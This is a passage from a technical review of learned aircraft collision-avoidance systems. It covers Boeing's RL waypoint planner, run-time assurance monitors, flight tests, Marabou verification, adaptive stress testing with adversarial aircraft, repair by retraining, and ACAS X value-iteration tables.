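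The radius of a turn is the speed divided by the turn rate in radians per second. At 70 metres per second, the tightest turn in the simulator has a radius of about 1,340 metres, while the Caravan could turn within a radius of 800 metres. The real aircraft should therefore be able to fly any path around the intruder that the agent finds in the simulator.

The spare turn rate also helps make up for the time a real aircraft needs to bank. If the Caravan takes 4 seconds to build up to 3 degrees per second, its heading falls about 6 degrees behind the simulated one. It can then catch up in 3 seconds by turning at 5 degrees per second. The aircraft has no such reserve for speeding up, because its maximum speed and acceleration are the same as in the simulator.

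Osipychev and colleagues argue that the conservative limits guarantee a feasible solution on the real aircraft, meaning a path it can follow. The table supports this for turns. However, the path is safe only if the intruder also behaves as the simulator predicts, and tighter limits on the ownship do not ensure that.

### Waypoints instead of direct control

Connecting the policy's output directly to the aircraft's controller proved unreliable. The mismatch in dynamics caused oscillations, and the policy amplified them because an RL policy can succeed without choosing smooth actions. A flight that swings left and right on its way back to the route receives the same +100 reward as a steady one.

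The designers therefore used the policy as a planner. On request, their program copies the current situation into the training simulator and runs the policy there. The program records a waypoint and its estimated arrival time every 20 simulated seconds. After 19 waypoints, it adds one from the original route and sends the list to the existing autopilot. The plan covers 400 seconds and takes less than 60 milliseconds to compute.

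The autopilot can then correct for differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one as it steers towards each waypoint. Osipychev and colleagues tested this in four encounters, with the intruder crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching head-on and flying the same course. The controller compensated for errors in position and arrival time. Another advantage of a complete path over step-by-step commands is that a person or a separate program can inspect it before the aircraft flies it.

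The drawback is that a 400-second plan relies on a 400-second prediction of the intruder's path. If an intruder flying at 60 metres per second changes course by only 5 degrees, it will be 1,000 metres from its predicted position after about 190 seconds, less than halfway through the plan. Boeing's planner responds to such a turn only when something requests a new plan, whereas a policy that chose each action from the latest observation could respond immediately.

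### Ten thousand random starts

In a batch test of more than 10,000 random starts, the policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. It failed to do one or both in the other 2%, about 200 runs. Osipychev and colleagues do not report how many of these were losses of separation and how many were flights that stayed clear but missed the route. They found that the agent had started too close to the intruder in the unresolved cases, and inferred from the angles and distances that most of these conflicts were inevitable.

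A short calculation shows how close is too close in one geometry. Suppose both aircraft fly at 70 metres per second, directly towards each other from a distance D, and the ownship immediately turns as tightly as it can. Once it has turned through an angle θ, in radians, the distances between the aircraft along and across the original course are:

x = D − Rθ − R sin θ

y = R(1 − cos θ)

R is the turn radius. At the simulator's turn-rate limit of 3 degrees per second, the smallest value of √(x² + y²) during the turn is 1,000 metres when D is about 3.4 km. If the turn starts any closer, 24 seconds or less before the aircraft would meet, no turn at constant speed can prevent a loss of separation. At the Caravan's limit of 5 degrees per second, this minimum starting distance falls to about 2.7 km. The real aircraft can therefore avoid some head-on conflicts that are inevitable in the simulator.

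The intruder flies straight and the dynamics are simple, so a search over possible manoeuvres could determine whether a collision was avoidable from each start in the test. Failures from starts where it was avoidable would be due to the policy. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022) presents a related algorithm that finds the states in which the controller's choice determines future safety, so that engineers can check the network there. Boeing's evidence on starting angles and distances makes its explanation plausible, but without such a search the share of avoidable failures remains unknown.

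Two simpler baselines would also help. The first is an ownship that never manoeuvres. If it would have lost separation in 9,000 of the 10,000 starts, 200 failures are a small share of the real conflicts, but if it would have done so in only 1,000, they could amount to 20%. The second is a geometric method such as MVP, which would show whether this task needs a learned policy. A formula should do well with one intruder on a straight course and perfect information.

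The training score is another reason to ask how hard the test was. It levelled off at an average of +75. If each episode earned exactly one of the three rewards, that means a success rate between 77% and 88%, depending on how many failures were losses of separation. A 98% success rate would average at least +96. The test starts may have been easier than the circle starts, or the random actions PPO takes while learning may have lowered the training score. The designers also adjusted the scoring during training, which could explain some of the difference.

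Osipychev and colleagues consider the failure rate relatively high and conclude that the system cannot work without a safety layer. This conclusion doesn't fit well with their explanation of the failures. If no manoeuvre could have resolved a conflict, a safety layer that takes over at the same moment can't resolve it either. Those cases need an earlier alert. A safety layer helps with failures in which another manoeuvre would have worked, and with faults that the batch test did not reveal.

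### A monitor with a second plan ready

A run-time monitor checks a complex component while it operates and hands control to a simpler one if the check fails. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains the reasoning behind such designs. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements as they can with ordinary software, so they accept that it may behave in unintended ways and build the surrounding system to keep that behaviour from affecting safety. The usual tests for unintended behaviour, which check that all the code has been exercised, don't help much either. According to Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, such coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network and cannot reveal missing training data.

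The standards organisation ASTM (2021) includes a machine-learning autopilot among the examples in its standard practice for run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certification, until engineers can prove enough about the networks themselves. The safety case then depends on the monitor and the backup, so the approach is worthwhile only if both are easier to verify than the network.

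Osipychev and colleagues refer readers to a separate paper for the assurance of their system, *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022), by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues. Cofer shows the monitor's design in his 2023 slides. It works in these steps:

1. The ownship receives the intruder's position by ADS-B, and a detect-and-avoid system raises an alert if the two aircraft may come too close.
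2. The neural network and a separate backup planner each produce an avoidance plan.
3. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the ownship's path under each plan.
4. It assesses the predicted paths, and a selector chooses between the network's plan and the backup.
5. The aircraft's autonomous control software carries out the chosen plan.

Because the network supplies a complete path, the monitor can reject a bad plan before the aircraft starts to fly it. Osipychev and colleagues also describe an in-flight check, in which the monitor adds up the differences between the aircraft's predicted and actual movement, then either requests a new plan or refuses to continue and switches to a backup mode. This check detects when the aircraft fails to follow its own plan, but it would miss an intruder that leaves its predicted path unless the monitor also updates its prediction of the intruder.

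Lowering the threshold for switching to the backup would let the monitor accept more bad plans, but raising it would make the monitor reject more sound ones. The training reward is the same whether the agent passes the intruder at 1,050 metres or at 3,000, so training doesn't teach the policy to leave a margin. If the monitor added 300 metres to the minimum to allow for prediction error, it would reject a plan that passes at 1,050 metres, even though the plan may be sound. Waiting to see how the encounter develops is also risky because the backup needs room to avoid the intruder. In the head-on example, it would have to take over while the aircraft were still at least 2.7 km apart.

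Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, handles the compromise by acting very late. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, one of the system's design principles is to manoeuvre only after a human pilot would have done so, which limits interference with the mission. A late prediction can be accurate because the ground doesn't move. The same rule is harder to apply to avoiding other aircraft, since an intruder may turn during the last few seconds.

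A backup also adds less safety than it would if it and the network failed independently. In that case, if the network failed in 2% of encounters and the backup in 5%, both would fail in only 0.1%. But neither can resolve an encounter that starts too late, and both planners and the monitor depend on the position that the intruder broadcasts. If that position is wrong by several hundred metres, the monitor may approve a dangerous plan from either planner.

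### Staged encounters at Moses Lake

The flights took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. Cofer's diagram shows two Boeing aircraft, one carrying the avoidance system and the other acting as the intruder. His slides illustrate four kinds of test: normal operation in various encounter geometries, a moving weather cell, a network the team had deliberately made defective, and a request for a new plan to extend the period the monitor could assess. He does not specify which of these the team flew and which it only simulated.

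The defective network tests the monitor more than the policy. Collins Aerospace took the same approach in an earlier phase of the project, when a monitor intervened after a simulated defect in a learned taxiing system. Such a test can show that the monitor detects a fault and that the switch works. But a fault that engineers insert may be easier to detect than one that arises in training, especially if the training fault appears only in a few encounter geometries.

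Cofer claims in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that run-time assurance guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviour in the flight demonstration. This guarantee can hold only if the positions are accurate, the intruder's motion is predicted correctly and the backup has enough time to work. The slides and the Boeing paper do not report how many encounters were flown, how close the aircraft came or how often the monitor switched, so a failure rate cannot be estimated from them.

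The demonstration is evidence that a policy trained in a very simple simulator could become part of a working system on a full-size aircraft. This was a substantial step because the program had to combine position data from two aircraft, convert it to the form used in training, produce a plan in time and return waypoints that the autopilot could fly. An error in any of these tasks could make a good policy fail, and many such errors would never appear in the training simulator.

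Staged encounters differ from ordinary traffic in ways that favour the system. The team knew that an intruder was coming, and the intruder broadcast its position. In ordinary uncontrolled airspace, an aircraft may have no ADS-B transmitter, turn towards a runway without warning or arrive at the same time as a third aircraft. Its pilot may also see the Caravan and manoeuvre to avoid it just as the system does the same. Staging lets the team test dangerous geometries that ordinary flying would rarely produce, but the success rate in staged encounters should not be taken as the rate to expect in service, and a safety claim would need far more encounters.

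Staged tests remain common for this reason, including the flights of an autonomous Caravan with ACAS X reported in AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026). They are more informative when the same system also flies comparable encounters in simulation. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) did this for a camera-based avoidance system, using a detailed simulation of the system and its surroundings and about 80 hours of flight tests. Its developers report similar avoidance performance in both. For Boeing's policy, comparing the predicted and achieved closest distances in each staged encounter would show how much of the 1,000-metre minimum was lost to differences between simulation and flight.

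### What a search of the network's inputs found

A network can fly well in staged encounters and still respond dangerously in others. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulation covers only a finite number of encounters, so it cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible one. Flight tests have the same limit. Julian and Kochenderfer instead calculate bounds on the network's outputs and then work out every way an encounter could develop. They proved some avoidance networks safe this way, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the assumed limits on how the aircraft could move.

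Cofer reports that a Boeing network was analysed with Marabou, a program that searches a whole range of inputs for any whose output breaks a stated rule. Boeing had developed several versions of its policy, and the one analysed had also flown. It controlled only the heading and had a minimum distance of 2,000 metres. The 98% result can't be applied to it directly, because that result was for a policy that also controlled speed and had a minimum of 1,000 metres.

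One of the rules concerned the moment when the aircraft are exactly at the minimum distance. If a turn could stop them from getting closer, the network should choose it. The rate at which the distance changes is:

rate = v₁ cos α − v₀ cos φ

Here v₀ and v₁ are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder, and φ and α are the angles between their courses and the line from the ownship to the intruder. Suppose both fly at 60 metres per second, with φ at 60 degrees and α at 62. The distance between them is shrinking at 1.8 metres per second. If the ownship turns 3 degrees away, φ becomes 63 degrees and the distance grows at 0.9 metres per second.

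Marabou found violations of this rule at every intruder direction the analysts sampled. They had restricted the search to courses within 3 degrees of each other, where a one-second turn can decide the outcome. Aircraft on such courses converge slowly, at most about 6 metres per second at these speeds, so a violation means a shallow loss of separation and usually leaves time to correct it. Cofer also reports a more worrying result, that the ownship did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. However, the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

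The analysts also defined the expected response in six typical situations, such as a head-on approach or an intruder coming from the right. In five of them, Marabou found inputs for which the network did not respond as expected. A single such input is enough to break a rule, so this does not mean that the network usually responds wrongly. A separate check tested small input changes around five sample situations. In one, such a change made the network switch from a hard left turn to a right turn. Sensor errors in that situation could make an aircraft swing from side to side.

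The analysts attribute the failures to training that seldom reached these critical states. Groot and colleagues tried to address the same shortage with denser traffic. If Boeing also used circle starts for this version, they would have contributed to the shortage, because they leave out aircraft on nearly parallel courses. The analysts suggest starting new training episodes from the situations that Marabou found, or training the network directly on the correct response to each. Either method would require a new analysis, because correcting one response can change others.

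## Searching for the encounters in which a learned policy fails

Marabou examines a network's response at a single moment, but most losses of separation follow from a series of decisions by several aircraft. Engineers simulate whole encounters to find these failures. The simplest method is to generate encounters at random and count the failures.

### The limit of random testing

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each encounter. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

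(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The second line follows because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

At one second of computing per encounter, a simulator can run three million tests in 35 days on one processor, or in about eight hours on 100. The bigger problem is that the resulting bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution of encounters in the tests. Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves an intruder that turns at the last moment, the simulator never generates such encounters, and the policy fails in half of them. The real failure rate is then at least one in 20,000 however many tests the policy has passed, or 50 times the bound of one in a million.

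Random tests also reveal little about how a policy fails. If a policy fails on average once in a million encounters, three million tests produce about three failures, which is probably too few to show a pattern.

### A tester that learns

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for failures deliberately, often by RL. The tester is now the agent, and the system under test is part of its environment. At each step the tester chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by the intruder, a gust of wind or a sensor error. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give it this reward:

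R = E if the encounter ends in a failure

R = −d if it ends without one

R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step

E is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The −d term gives a higher reward for a pass at 600 feet than for one at 6,000, so the tester can learn which encounters come nearer to failure before it has found any failures. In the last line, p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s under a model of ordinary traffic. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the encounters that end in failure, the tester gets the highest reward for the most likely one.

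Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, counting near mid-air collisions as failures. The tester chose how the pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. The prototypes did not expose their internal state, so the tester worked by setting the simulator's random-number seeds. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. A tree search tried many sequences, returning most often to the opening seeds that had earned high rewards while still trying less-explored ones.

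The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting situations. Given equal computing time, random sampling found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting situations were already likely to lead to a near mid-air collision and the search then made them worse. The other 82 situations are not proven safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an advisory, so the pilot's aircraft was below the other when it began to climb. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received contradictory coordination messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which is some evidence that the method finds real weaknesses and not only quirks of the simulator.

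### Adversaries among learned policies

Lee and colleagues tested encounters of two or three aircraft. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended AST to a sector in which many aircraft follow a learned policy. It tested Brittain and Wei's 2019 system, which preceded D2MAV-A and observes only a fixed number of nearby aircraft. The sector has two routes that cross once. Thirty aircraft enter it at intervals of four to six minutes. As in the D2MAV-A tests, each aircraft stays on its route and the policy controls only its speed.

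Some of the aircraft are adversaries. They are limited in the same way, but they learn with PPO to come close to other aircraft:

r = 1 if d < 3

r = α + δd if 3 ≤ d < 10

r = 0 if d ≥ 10

Here d is the distance in nautical miles to the closest aircraft, and the constants keep the reward between 0 and 1. This is essentially D2MAV-A's separation penalty with the sign reversed. It may reward an adversary more for staying near another aircraft than for causing a loss of separation, because the adversary leaves the simulation after a loss and so receives the reward of 1 only once. If α were 1 and δ were −0.1, an adversary would receive 0.6 at every step spent 4 NM from the closest aircraft, and two such steps would give it more reward than a loss. Much smaller constants would mostly remove the problem, but Guo and colleagues do not give the values they used.

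The adversaries share one network, as D2MAV-A's aircraft do. The simulator assigns the roles at random in each training run, so an adversary may be ahead of its target in one run and behind it in the next. Guo and colleagues randomised the roles to stop adversaries from memorising moves that work only in a fixed order of aircraft. They did not train a version with fixed roles, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

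For comparison, they ran adversaries that chose their actions at random. The table gives the average number of aircraft that lost separation per run, over 200 runs. The last two columns count only losses of separation between aircraft that both flew the policy under test.

| Adversaries | All losses: learned | All losses: random | Policy against policy: learned | Policy against policy: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
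| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Learning clearly helped with one or two adversaries but gave almost no advantage with five. A single learned adversary accounted for an average of 1.84 failed aircraft per run. Each loss normally involves two aircraft, so the adversary must have caused a loss in about 92% of runs, compared with about 52% for a random adversary.

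Guo and colleagues then added aircraft that receive no information about other traffic and hold their speed. The learned adversaries produced more failures than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations tested. Some of the totals are hard to explain. Adding one such aircraft to five adversaries raised the number of failed aircraft from 5.30 to 9.11, but with two adversaries, it lowered the number from 3.89 to 3.14. Differences between training runs may be responsible.

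The silent aircraft gave perhaps the most worrying result. In runs with one silent aircraft and one adversary, the silent aircraft lost separation with an aircraft flying the policy about half the time. It did so about as often as a random adversary, even though holding speed is ordinary behaviour. The policy seems to depend on other aircraft making room, and SACD-A may have depended on this too in the New York simulations.

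### Searching over traffic settings

A second search leaves every aircraft under the tested policy and changes the conditions in which they fly. Each trial gives the number of failures for one setting of the speed limits. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the number for untried settings, with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. The next trial uses the setting with the highest value of:

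μ + kσ

Bayesian optimisation can choose the next setting to test by adding k times the uncertainty to the predicted number of failures and picking the setting with the highest total. Suppose one setting has 1.2 predicted failures with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.4. With k = 2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the search tries the second setting, where a test would provide more information.

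A third search combines the two. The Bayesian part chooses the minimum speed and the number of adversaries before each run, and the PPO network flies the adversaries. The table compares the highest average number of failed aircraft found by each search with the highest found by random choices.

| What the search controls | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
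| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed, number of adversaries and their actions | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The guided search did better each time, but these results are the best of many trials, so they are inflated by luck and can't be compared directly with the 200-run averages in the previous table. The combined search also got stuck for long periods at settings that were worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

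Some of these failures may have been unavoidable for any policy. The policy can act only by changing speed, and the normal speed range in the sector is 156 to 346 knots. The search could raise the minimum to 280 and lower the maximum to 300, leaving a range of 20 knots. Guo and colleagues do not report which limits gave 5.40, or whether any policy could have kept the aircraft apart under them.

### What a discovered failure proves

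Finding a failure proves that the policy can fail, but gives little information about how often it will. The adversary's 92% would matter a great deal if one real run in 100 included an aircraft that behaved like the adversary, but would hardly affect the risk if the figure were one in 100 million. The reward used by Guo and colleagues has no likelihood term, so it is the same in both cases.

A likelihood term would change which failures the search returns. Suppose recorded aircraft hold their speed in 95% of 12-second steps, slow down in 2.5%, and accelerate in 2.5%. A 20-step failure that needs a speed change at every step has a log probability of about −74. One that needs only two changes has a log probability of about −8, so the search would rank it higher. Such a failure is easier to imagine in real traffic and probably more useful to an engineer.

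The term is only as good as the traffic model, however. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent given the current state, but one cause can produce a series of disturbances, as with lost position reports. A pilot with a broken radio, for example, will miss every instruction. A search that relies on this model would wrongly treat such a failure as practically impossible.

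The model can also overestimate a danger. In one type of failure in the ACAS X tests, a pilot flew level and then suddenly dived or climbed towards the other aircraft. The simulator left out traffic advisories, which would normally have warned that pilot beforehand, so Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than their model predicts. Another failure began from a position that the aircraft may not realistically have been able to reach. Likelihood is also only a secondary aim in their reward, so the search will return an implausible failure if it can't reach a plausible one.

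Another answer is to forbid some of the adversary's behaviour. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) searched for situations in which a learned ship controller breaks the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Their adversary had to obey the same rules, for instance by holding its course and speed when it had the right of way. They also used only one adversary, because two could easily force the ship to break one rule or another. These limits make it more likely that the controller is at fault when it breaks a rule, but they also prevent the search from testing it against a ship that breaks the rules, as a real one might.

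*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a policy could have avoided a failure. The test compares two situations, one strictly easier than the other. If the policy succeeds in the harder situation but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. An aircraft version could remove one intruder from an encounter. If the policy kept clear of three intruders but lost separation when one of them was removed, it could have avoided that loss, provided that the intruders don't react to the ownship or each other.

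### Repair without retraining

The 2023 study only finds failures, though Guo and colleagues suggest that engineers could use them to improve the policy. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, the same researchers (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) had already added a safety module to D2MAV-A that needs no further training and uses no discovered failures.

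At each decision the module makes five copies of the aircraft's observation and adds a little random noise to each. It then runs the network five times on every copy, each time with a random 20% of the units in two of its layers switched off, a technique called dropout. The five runs give a probability for each action, and the module uses these probabilities to draw one action per copy. The aircraft takes the action drawn most often. An action that depends on one exact input value or a few units in the network will therefore usually not be selected.

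The policy had been trained in one simple sector. Guo and colleagues tested it in three more complex ones, with 50 runs in each. The table gives the average number of aircraft that left the sector without a loss of separation. The total was apparently 30, as in the 2020 tests.

| Sector | Policy alone | With noise | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
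| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

The first column shows that D2MAV-A lost separation for roughly four to seven aircraft in 30 on unfamiliar routes, although it had scored almost perfectly on routes it had trained on. The module helped everywhere, and most in dense traffic, where it raised the score in sector C from 18.8 to 29.2. But the full module never did better than the better of its two halves, and in sector D about five aircraft still failed. Part of the gain may come from the vote alone, because D2MAV-A's policy gives probabilities for its actions, and a vote makes unlikely choices rarer. A comparison with always taking the most probable action would have helped test this.

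These tests used routes and densities outside the module's training, but no adversaries or silent aircraft. The 2023 search tested a different policy without the module. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) also considers protection in flight, either to complement robust training or to replace it, for drones with unreliable satellite positions.

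### Retraining on the failures

Retraining on discovered failures has a direct precedent in collision avoidance, although in that case the network learned from labelled examples rather than through RL. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for drones. Their program, CureFuzz, makes small changes to the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and keeps promising variants, favouring those in which the system performs badly, a small change alters the outcome, or the aircraft pass through unfamiliar states.

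CureFuzz measures how unfamiliar a state is by training one small network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction is poor for states unlike those already encountered, so a large error indicates a new kind of situation.

In 12 hours, CureFuzz found an average of 268 collisions. After the network was retrained on these failures, a second run found 73% fewer. *MDPFuzz* (2021), which describes an earlier program of the same type, reports that a similar repair removed 79% of crashes without loss of accuracy.

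Running the same search again is a fairly weak test of a retrained policy, because it tends to cover the same situations. When He and colleagues divided the possible situations into a fine grid, the 268 collisions fell into only 17 distinct groups, so many were near-repeats. In a game where three agents must avoid each other, CureFuzz found 85 collisions and a rival search found 185. Most of the 185 were near the edges of the permitted area, which CureFuzz seldom tested. Retraining on the failures from one search could leave most of the other's failures in place. He and colleagues' 73% is good evidence that retraining fixes failures of a known kind, but little evidence that it fixes new kinds.

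Müller and colleagues included the search in training. In every round, an optimiser looks for movements of the other ship that make the current policy break a rule, and PPO then trains the policy on a pool of these situations. They tested the result on 10,000 random situations and 10,000 found by the search. The study covered three search methods.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training on failures |
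|---|---|---|
| Rule obeyed when it applied, random situations | 78% | 89–90% |
| Rule obeyed when it applied, searched situations | 36% | 72–73% |
| Share of random situations in which a rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Goal reached, random situations | 75% | 44–47% |

The retrained ships were much better at obeying the rules in an encounter, but they also got into more encounters. Across all random situations, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, and the ships reached their destinations far less often. The searched test set came from the training pools of all the retrained policies, so most of its situations were new to any one policy. But they involved the same types of encounter and the same rules, so the test again covered new examples more than new kinds of failure.

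Eniser and colleagues instead started some training episodes from states where testing had shown the policy to be weak, similar to restarting near danger. In six simple games and driving tasks, this clearly reduced the number of weak states in two, slightly reduced it in two more and gave mixed results in the rest. They counted weak states in the same fixed pool that supplied the new starting points, so a policy could improve its score by learning those particular states. They warn of overfitting when a task has few weak states, and they found that an unstable learner can forget how to handle ordinary starts while training on difficult ones.

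Zongo and colleagues used a related method for drones, training a policy against false positions, but they generated the attacks with a formula instead of searching for failures. With exact positions, the robust policy was about as safe as the ordinary one. The ordinary policy began to fail once attacks corrupted more than about a quarter of observations, and it reached about 18 near mid-air collisions per run when they corrupted 95%. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their method only with ordinary training, so simple random noise might have worked as well. They also tested the policy on the same type of attack they used in training.

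A stronger test of any repair would withhold whole categories of failure from retraining. An engineer could retrain a separation policy on adversaries that brake suddenly, then test it against silent aircraft and with a search method not used in training. The engineer would also have to restart the random tests, because the 3/n bound applies to one fixed policy and retraining produces a different one. These tests need new encounters, since a policy trained on the old ones may pass them without being any safer elsewhere.

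Retraining can also make a policy fail in encounters it used to handle. Lee and colleagues developed a version of AST for finding such cases. It runs two systems in parallel from the same starting situation and rewards the tester when one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS from 2,700 starting situations, and found 28 near mid-air collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. In several of the 28, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier, while ACAS X had waited to avoid unnecessary alerts. Engineers could compare a repaired policy with its predecessor in the same way to find encounters that the repair made worse.

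## ACAS X: collision avoidance computed from models of recorded encounters

A learning agent's value estimates are poor for states it rarely visits. The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, avoided this problem by using a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, instead of learning from simulated flights. From this model, a computer calculates the value of each possible advisory in every state on a grid, however rare the state is. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out this approach.

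TCAS relies on rules written by engineers. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes these rules as difficult to modify or combine with new kinds of sensor. With ACAS X, engineers can change the model or the reward and compute new tables. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu), and helicopters and air taxis (Xr).

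### Working backwards from the closest point

The method is called dynamic programming, and the form used here is value iteration. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The computer starts with a rough value for every state and action, then repeatedly updates them all:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

As before, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The designers supply T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

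In a small example, two aircraft are certain to cross horizontally, so only their vertical separation matters. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are within 100 feet vertically when they cross. The reward is −1 for a near mid-air collision and −0.02 for each step with an advisory, with no discounting. Without an advisory, the separation stays in the same 100-foot band with probability 0.5 and moves one band up or down with probability 0.25 each. From the lowest band, it stays or grows with equal probability. With an advisory, it grows by one band with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays the same because the pilot was slow. The table gives the value of each state and the better choice.

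| Steps left | Under 100 ft | 100–200 ft | 200–300 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.12, advise | −0.02, advise | 0, wait |
| 2 | −0.05, advise | −0.022, advise | −0.005, wait |
| 3 | −0.036, wait | −0.025, wait | −0.008, wait |

In the lowest band with two steps left, waiting has a value of 0.5 × (−0.12) + 0.5 × (−0.02) = −0.07. An advisory is better, with a value of −0.02 + 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.12) = −0.05. With three steps left, waiting is better even in the lowest band, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and an advisory will probably still work one step later. A real table can delay alerts for the same reason, which reduces nuisance alerts but leaves less time if something goes wrong.

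In flight, the system can't determine exactly which state it is in. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) name noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour among the main difficulties of the design. ACAS X therefore estimates a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to weight the table's values when averaging them. Suppose two steps remain, and the separation is either under 100 feet or between 200 and 300 feet. If the smaller separation has a probability of 30%, waiting averages −0.025 and an advisory −0.029, so the system waits. At 50%, the averages are −0.038 and −0.035, so it issues the advisory.

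The finished system is much larger than this. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, gives the size of the tables as 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa and 5 gigabytes for ACAS Xu. The system also uses hundreds of ordinary algorithms, for example to stop it from advising a descent near the ground. The published standards define these algorithms but omit the model and reward used to compute the tables, so outsiders can test the tables but can't recompute them.

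### Why one table cannot cover several intruders

In a horizontal encounter with one intruder, the state might consist of the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speed of each aircraft. With 20 grid values for each of these five quantities, the table has 3.2 million states. Each additional intruder adds four quantities, which multiplies the number of states by 160,000. A table for two intruders would have about 500 billion states, and one for three would have about 8 × 10¹⁶.

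Even with a single intruder, the three-dimensional problem can be too large to solve. According to Stroeve, the designers of ACAS Xu therefore calculated vertical and horizontal advice separately. Each set of advice is optimal for its own model, but the combination may not be the best three-dimensional manoeuvre.

For several intruders, the usual solution is to look up each one in the single-intruder table and combine the values. Suppose a left turn has a value of −0.7 for one intruder and −0.05 for another, while flying straight has a value of −0.4 for each. Adding the values favours the left turn (−0.75 versus −0.8), while using each action's lowest value favours flying straight (−0.4 versus −0.7). Earlier research found that using the lowest value was safer.

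Both rules can make a situation look safer than it is, because the value for each intruder is computed as if the ownship will deal with that intruder alone from the next step on. One value may depend on a left turn in ten seconds and the other on a right turn at the same moment.

### How recorded traffic becomes an encounter model

Engineers test the tables in simulated encounters, which should resemble those in real airspace. They generate the simulated encounters from an encounter model, usually a Bayesian network fitted to radar recordings. The network gives the probability of each quantity that describes an encounter, conditional on some of the others. These quantities include the distances between the aircraft and their relative heading at the closest point of approach, and each aircraft's altitude, airspeed, vertical speed, turn rate and acceleration.

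For common situations, fitting the model is close to counting. If 300 of 1,000 recorded aircraft in some altitude band were descending, the model assigns descent a probability of about 30% there. To generate an encounter, the program might draw an altitude first, then a speed typical of that altitude, then a vertical speed that fits both. It can produce millions of new encounters with the same statistics as the recordings, except for any relationships that the network leaves out. If pilots tend to turn and descend together on one approach route, but the network treats the two as independent, simulated aircraft will do both at once less often than real ones.

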